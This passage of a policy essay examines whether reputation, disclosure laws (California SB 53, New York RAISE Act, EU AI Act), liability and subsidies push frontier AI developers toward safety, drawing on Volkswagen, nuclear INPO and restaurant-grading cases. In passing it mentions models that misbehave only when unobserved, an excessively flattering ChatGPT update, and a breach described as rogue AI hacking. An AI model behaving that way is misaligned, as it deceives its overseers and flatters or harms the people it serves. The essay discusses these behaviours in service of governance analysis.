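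Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the pessimists are wrong about the direction of the race. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful reasons to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for the many cases where nobody wants to buy a model that ignores instructions. It is less convincing for behavior that appears only when a model is unobserved, or for the decision to hold back a model that works well.

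Anthropic does not claim that the race to the top is enough, as Adler acknowledged. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called voluntary steps by companies a "no-brainer" but said that government action binding everyone would also be necessary to some extent. Two months later, GovAI observed that a company that blames a collective action problem for its broken promise should lobby harder for strong rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones, which largely concedes Adler's point about the floor.

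Despite the concession, the company split openly with part of the movement it came from. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the community's researchers and policy experts were long among the company's closest allies. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September over safety concerns. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

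A spokesperson answered that Anthropic had sought to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to make companies compete on safety. The critics object partly to that strategy, because Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to set an example for other frontier developers, and each advance it makes gives them a reason to hurry. If its example slightly improves safeguards everywhere but also brings dangerous models forward by a year, the net effect could be harmful. Nobody has measured either effect, so the disagreement depends largely on how fast people think rivals would have moved without Anthropic.

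### When one company's scandal hurts the others

The best evidence that companies share a reputation comes from the car industry. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. BMW and Mercedes-Benz had no part in this, but buyers associated all three with German engineering.

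Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used the Volkswagen scandal as a natural experiment. They first used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in other German carmakers' sales after the news with the change in sales of non-German cars. This removes the effect of anything that affected all carmakers equally, such as fuel prices. They also estimated how buyers trade off price, brand and other features, which puts a dollar value on lost trust. These estimates help to separate the sales BMW lost through shared blame from the sales it gained from Volkswagen customers, which would otherwise hide part of the damage.

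Consumers valued the other German manufacturers' cars at $2,057 less on average after the scandal. Bachmann and colleagues estimate that this reduced those companies' annual sales by 34.6%.

The second figure is hard to reconcile with actual sales, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A 34.6% reduction means sales would have been about 53% higher without the damage, yet BMW's US sales fell by only about a tenth in 2016 and those of Mercedes-Benz barely changed. Discounts and former Volkswagen customers may have made up some of the difference, but it seems unlikely that either company's sales were about to grow by half.

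The Volkswagen case shows that a careful company can lose business over a rival's conduct that it had no power to prevent. But Volkswagen also cheated its own buyers by lying about "clean diesel", in addition to harming everyone who breathed the exhaust, so the case can't show whether customers would punish a whole industry for harm to strangers alone.

AI customers have so far distinguished between developers. When OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, Claude gained users, as rivals do when a scandal is confined to one company. But an AI disaster might also damage the reputations of developers that did not cause it, especially if people blamed the technology itself, as many Americans blamed the entire chemical industry after Bhopal.

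### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Few people outside the industry knew or cared which utility ran the plant. American nuclear companies realized that another accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against all of them, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

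Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but no law required one. The plants pay for INPO themselves. Its teams, which include experienced plant operators, visit every US reactor and compare what they find with the best practice elsewhere.

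In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the result, drawing on well over a hundred interviews. He depicts safety practice before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. The book's title is a phrase the industry used to describe its own situation.

INPO turned this shared danger into personal pressure on executives. Each year it gathers the chief executives of the nuclear companies for a closed session and shows them their plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant ranks at the bottom has to sit among peers who know it endangers theirs. The public does not see the ranking, which makes operators more willing to admit faults but leaves outsiders unable to check INPO's work.

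Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter about nuclear power, says that membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. He traces the whole arrangement to the Price-Anderson Act, which requires every operator to contribute if an accident at one plant exhausts that plant's own liability cover. In his view, this made the operators each other's insurers and created a "suicide pact".

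The law probably mattered less than he suggests. In 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, and no accident has triggered it. Operators stood to lose much more if a nationwide shutdown closed a plant worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They did later take on more of each other's risk, through a mutual company that insures their plants and charges less to those with good INPO ratings.

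Peer pressure also had a clear limit. INPO privately criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control room staff had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, where it had far more influence now that the plant was earning nothing. The company's two top executives soon left.

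US reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and close to 90% by the early 2000s, mainly because they broke down less and spent less time shut down for refueling. INPO was not the only cause, since the regulator also became stricter and competition in electricity markets later rewarded plants that kept running. Still, the figures suggest that safety and profit were aligned. A meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor, and many of the habits that prevent one also prevent ordinary breakdowns.

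Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The oil industry set up a safety center in 2011, but placed it within its main lobbying organization.

### What AI developers have in common with them

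Frontier developers have some of the conditions that made INPO work.

| Condition | US nuclear operators in the 1980s | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Several dozen, all licensed | Fewer at the frontier, but others can catch up without a license |
| Competition | Little, since most were regional monopolies | Intense |
| Inspection by peers | Regular visits to every plant | Occasional tests of each other's models |
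| Power to stop a company | The regulator could close a plant | In the US, a general power to block releases is still a proposal |
| Insurance | Hard to get without INPO membership | Not tied to any common inspection |

Peer pressure should be easier among AI developers because the leading companies are few enough for their chief executives to meet and agree on standards. But companies outside that group matter more than they did in nuclear power. A utility could not open a reactor without a license, whereas a developer that ignored the group's standards could still release a powerful model for anyone to download.

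Competition is probably the biggest obstacle. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by showing a colleague from Georgia how it maintained its pumps, but an AI developer that let rivals inspect its training methods might lose its lead. Independent inspectors bound to secrecy could solve that problem. Any agreement to delay models would also raise problems under competition law.

Developers also disagree about whether an accident at one of them would hurt them all. Even if they agreed that it would, each might keep racing, as models of an AI race predict. Nuclear operators faced the same problem and began policing each other after a highly visible accident destroyed a reactor. But if a terrorist used a chatbot to make a weapon, the developer's data centers would be undamaged, and investigators might not know which chatbot was used.

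The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 alarmed the industry but did not lead it to create anything like INPO. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to strengthen its defenses. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition for a slowdown, and one of them, Leo Gao, wrote that survival required developers to coordinate.

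By September, OpenAI was preparing a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI safety laws, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Under its own policy, OpenAI would still decide what to disclose, whereas nuclear operators gave up that decision when they let INPO's inspectors into their plants.

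## What disclosure, liability and regulation add

AI developers decide what outsiders learn about their safety work, but governments can require them to disclose some of it. Governments can also change how much a developer loses by being careless or pays to be careful.

### What each support changes

Without outside support, reputation protects safety work only if a developer's yearly margin π is at least *rs*/(*qL*). With legal penalties and public money added, keeping up the work pays if

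$$q\left(\frac{L\pi}{r} + D\right) \ge (1-\sigma)\,s$$

Here *D* is what the developer pays in fines and damages once its cuts are exposed, and σ is the share of the cost of safety work that a government covers. As before, *q* is the yearly chance of exposure, *L* the share of margin lost, *r* the interest rate and *s* the yearly saving from cutting.

Disclosure rules and audits raise *q*. Fines and liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, raise *D*. Minimum safety standards lower *s*, because a developer can't save money by skipping tests it must pass before selling a model. Subsidies and government customers that pay extra for careful work raise σ.

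The developer in the earlier example could save $1 billion a year, with a 5% chance of exposure, a 20% loss of margin and a 10% interest rate.

| Outside support | Yearly margin needed to protect the work |
|---|---|
| None | $10 billion |
| Disclosure raises the chance of exposure to 20% | $2.5 billion |
| The developer owes $10 billion after exposure | $5 billion |
| A well-enforced rule compels 60% of the work | $4 billion |
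| A government pays a quarter of the cost | $7.5 billion |
| Disclosure and the $10 billion liability together | None |

If customers don't mind harm to strangers, *L* is zero and disclosure by itself achieves nothing. Liability then has to supply the whole incentive. At a 5% chance of exposure, a $10 billion liability is an expected loss of $500 million, half of what the work costs. At 20%, the expected loss is $2 billion, twice the cost.

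Liability can work even when courts make developers pay for only part of the harm. In the earlier example, $1 million of testing prevents $3 million of expected harm, $400,000 of it to customers. The developer would break even on that testing if it had to pay for about 23% of the harm to everyone else. But liability, like reputation, is weak when nobody can trace the harm or when the harm exceeds what the company is worth.

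A minimum rule also helps in a race because rivals have to do the safety work too. But it must be strong enough and apply to the right companies. A low minimum changes nothing in Tsoy's model, and it can make products less safe in Laufer and colleagues' model.

### Grade cards in restaurant windows

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County is a well-measured case of disclosure making reputation effective. Inspectors had checked restaurant kitchens for years, but restaurants did not have to show diners the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted for grade cards, and from January 1998 inspectors issued an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Cities within the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the cards.

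Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Where restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so slipping from an A to a B now cost it roughly $13,000 a year.

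Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. These estimates account for two changes in the scoring rules that also raised scores.

Reputation improved restaurant hygiene somewhat by itself, and much more once people could see the grades. Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain and having many repeat customers both encouraged good hygiene, though franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's name. Yet an article in Choices reports that only 25% of the county's restaurants had the equivalent of an A before the grade cards were introduced.

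Researchers disagree about whether the food became safer. Jin and Leslie (2003) also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell 20%. They took this as evidence that kitchens had improved and that inspectors had not just become more lenient.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness was already falling there. When they ran the original analysis on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

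Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such a spread would require an immediate effect of equal size across ten counties and 55,000 square miles. Investigators had traced much of the outbreak to a single egg ranch, and illness had been declining since 1994.

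The salmonella explanation is much more convincing. Ho and colleagues offer no evidence against the revenue and score results, which they did not re-examine. But without the hospital data, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project mentions grade inflation in San Diego and some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

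Later evidence supports the finding that customers respond to disclosure. When the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores in San Francisco, purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

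Diners had a reason to read restaurant hygiene grade cards, because their own health was at stake, and inspectors can directly observe problems such as cockroaches. A similar grade for an AI developer's bioweapon safeguards would need a test that people trust and buyers who care about the result.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to disclose some of their safety work. The two state laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

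| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | A summary of training data; most safety documents go to regulators |
| Incidents they must report | Mainly catastrophic harm, and injury or death from loss of control or stolen weights | Much the same | Serious incidents, including harm to health, property or basic rights |
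| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. This definition leaves out most fraud, abusive imagery and hacking. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

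New York's largest fine, $3 million, is very small next to a frontier developer's revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in $3 million about every 23 minutes. The largest European fine would be far larger, at about $2 billion for a company with four such quarters, or 12% of one quarter's revenue. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue, it would be about $390 million.

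A $2 billion fine would be an expected loss of only $100 million a year if the chance of exposure were 5%. The fine would deter a developer from saving $1 billion only if regulators were at least 50% likely to catch the developer.

New York has a potentially stronger threat. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's business law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of fees. Losing access to New York's banks and law firms would cost a developer far more than $3 million. But a developer that is careless about safety can still file the statement and pay the fees.

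With fines this small, the state laws have to work mainly through publicity, but both states keep much of the most useful information secret. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to a digest by CalMatters. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the same exemption in New York. Secrecy may make developers more candid, as it did for nuclear operators, and it keeps details from attackers. It also means that reporting an incident makes regulators more likely to learn about it, but not necessarily customers.

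Outsiders can already check developers' conduct against their published frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Before California's law, such a lapse would have been another broken promise, but a developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine. Customers would also take a finding by the state's attorney general more seriously than a campaigner's accusation.

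Few of these disclosures are independently checked, so most are only the developer's own account. CSIS reports that lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from both the California and the New York bills. Illinois kept it in the law it approved in 2026.

American lawmakers have also mostly avoided creating new liability for AI developers. The main state bills of 2025 departed from an earlier California proposal that would have made developers liable (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's act gives victims no new right to sue (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). They can still sue under ordinary law, as the families and states suing OpenAI have done.

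### Why rules may disappoint

Companies influence the rules that bind them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators made late changes that cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and made developers' assessments of their internally used models confidential. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York lowered its fines from $10 million and $30 million.

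Such changes do not prove regulatory capture, in which an agency or legislature comes to serve the industry it oversees. Some may have been needed to pass any law. But most people who understand frontier models work for developers or may do so later, which makes capture harder to avoid.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. A likely reason is that California had conceded a requirement of actual injury, and nobody was physically hurt. A month later OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

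Regulation also takes effect slowly. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, 18 months before it takes effect. The office that will run it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

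Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while late ones leave society exposed. They favor letting developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies would then check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

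The state laws may not last, either. According to CSIS, the Trump administration set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Congress to override those it considers burdensome.

Companies may satisfy the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. Leslie warned in a Stanford GSB article (2005) that health insurers graded like restaurants might chase the best grade even if the criteria were wrong for them. Under the AI laws, a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep it vague. The laws also let a developer rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when California's law was already in force.

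Small fines can weaken people's sense of duty. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Six centers began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those centers roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra time. A developer might treat a $1 million fine as the price of skipping a report.

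That comparison has limits, because the late parents got no press coverage. A developer fined for hiding a safety problem would also get bad publicity, and the fine might convince customers that the accusation was true.

### Paying for safety instead

A government can use tax credits to encourage safety work without requiring it. Developers choose the methods, so officials don't have to predict which tests will matter in two years. The credits also don't punish a careful company for admitting a fault. If a race has made safety work too expensive for any one developer, the credits address that directly by lowering the cost.

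There is good evidence that tax credits can increase research. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that a more generous British credit substantially raised research spending at the companies that qualified. An ordinary research credit would not favor safety, because it rewards capability research too. A credit for safety alone would need a definition that keeps companies from relabeling other work as safety research. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated that when China cut taxes for companies that spent enough on research, relabeled expenses made up about a quarter of the research reported. Relabeling other work as safety research would be at least as easy.

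The public would also pay for a lot of work that would have happened anyway. If a 25% credit persuaded a developer to raise its safety spending from $2 billion to $2.4 billion a year, the government would pay $600 million for $400 million of extra work. A credit against profit tax is worth little to a company that loses money, unless the government pays it in cash.

The size of the credit matters too. In the $1 million testing example, a developer rewarded only for protecting customers would need a 60% credit to break even.

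Government purchasing can create demand that ordinary customers don't. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, and within a few years most new models did. Manufacturers found it simpler to build one efficient machine than to make a special version for the government. An agency that bought only AI models with independently tested misuse safeguards might have the same effect, since a developer would probably use those safeguards for its other customers too.

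Government customers that demand safety also give a developer more reason to protect its reputation. If agencies provided 10% of its margin, and a safety scandal would drive away all of them and a fifth of its other business, the margin needed in the first example would fall from $10 billion to about $7 billion. This works only if officials want safer models. The Pentagon instead used its buying power to punish Anthropic for limiting how its models could be used.

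Governments can also contribute expertise and equipment. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five developers before release, and that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for pre-release access. California's law starts the planning process for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give outside researchers some of the processing power they lack. These measures are cheap and unlikely to do harm, but a developer in a hurry can decline to take part.

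### What reputation can do that law cannot

Reputational pressure can address problems that no legislator has foreseen. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days, and no rule against such flattery would have been ready in time. OpenAI also tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach before any new law required it, though fear of such a law may have contributed.

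Reputation can reward safety work above the legal minimum. A rule can require a test, but it can hardly require a researcher to keep looking for problems after the test finds none. A developer that wants to be known as the most careful has a reason to pay for that further work if customers, investors or future staff can find out about it.

Reputation also works across borders more easily than law does. A hospital in Brazil can refuse a model because of something its developer did in California, without waiting for Brazil's legislature. A customer may also act on a well-founded suspicion, without the proof a court would need.
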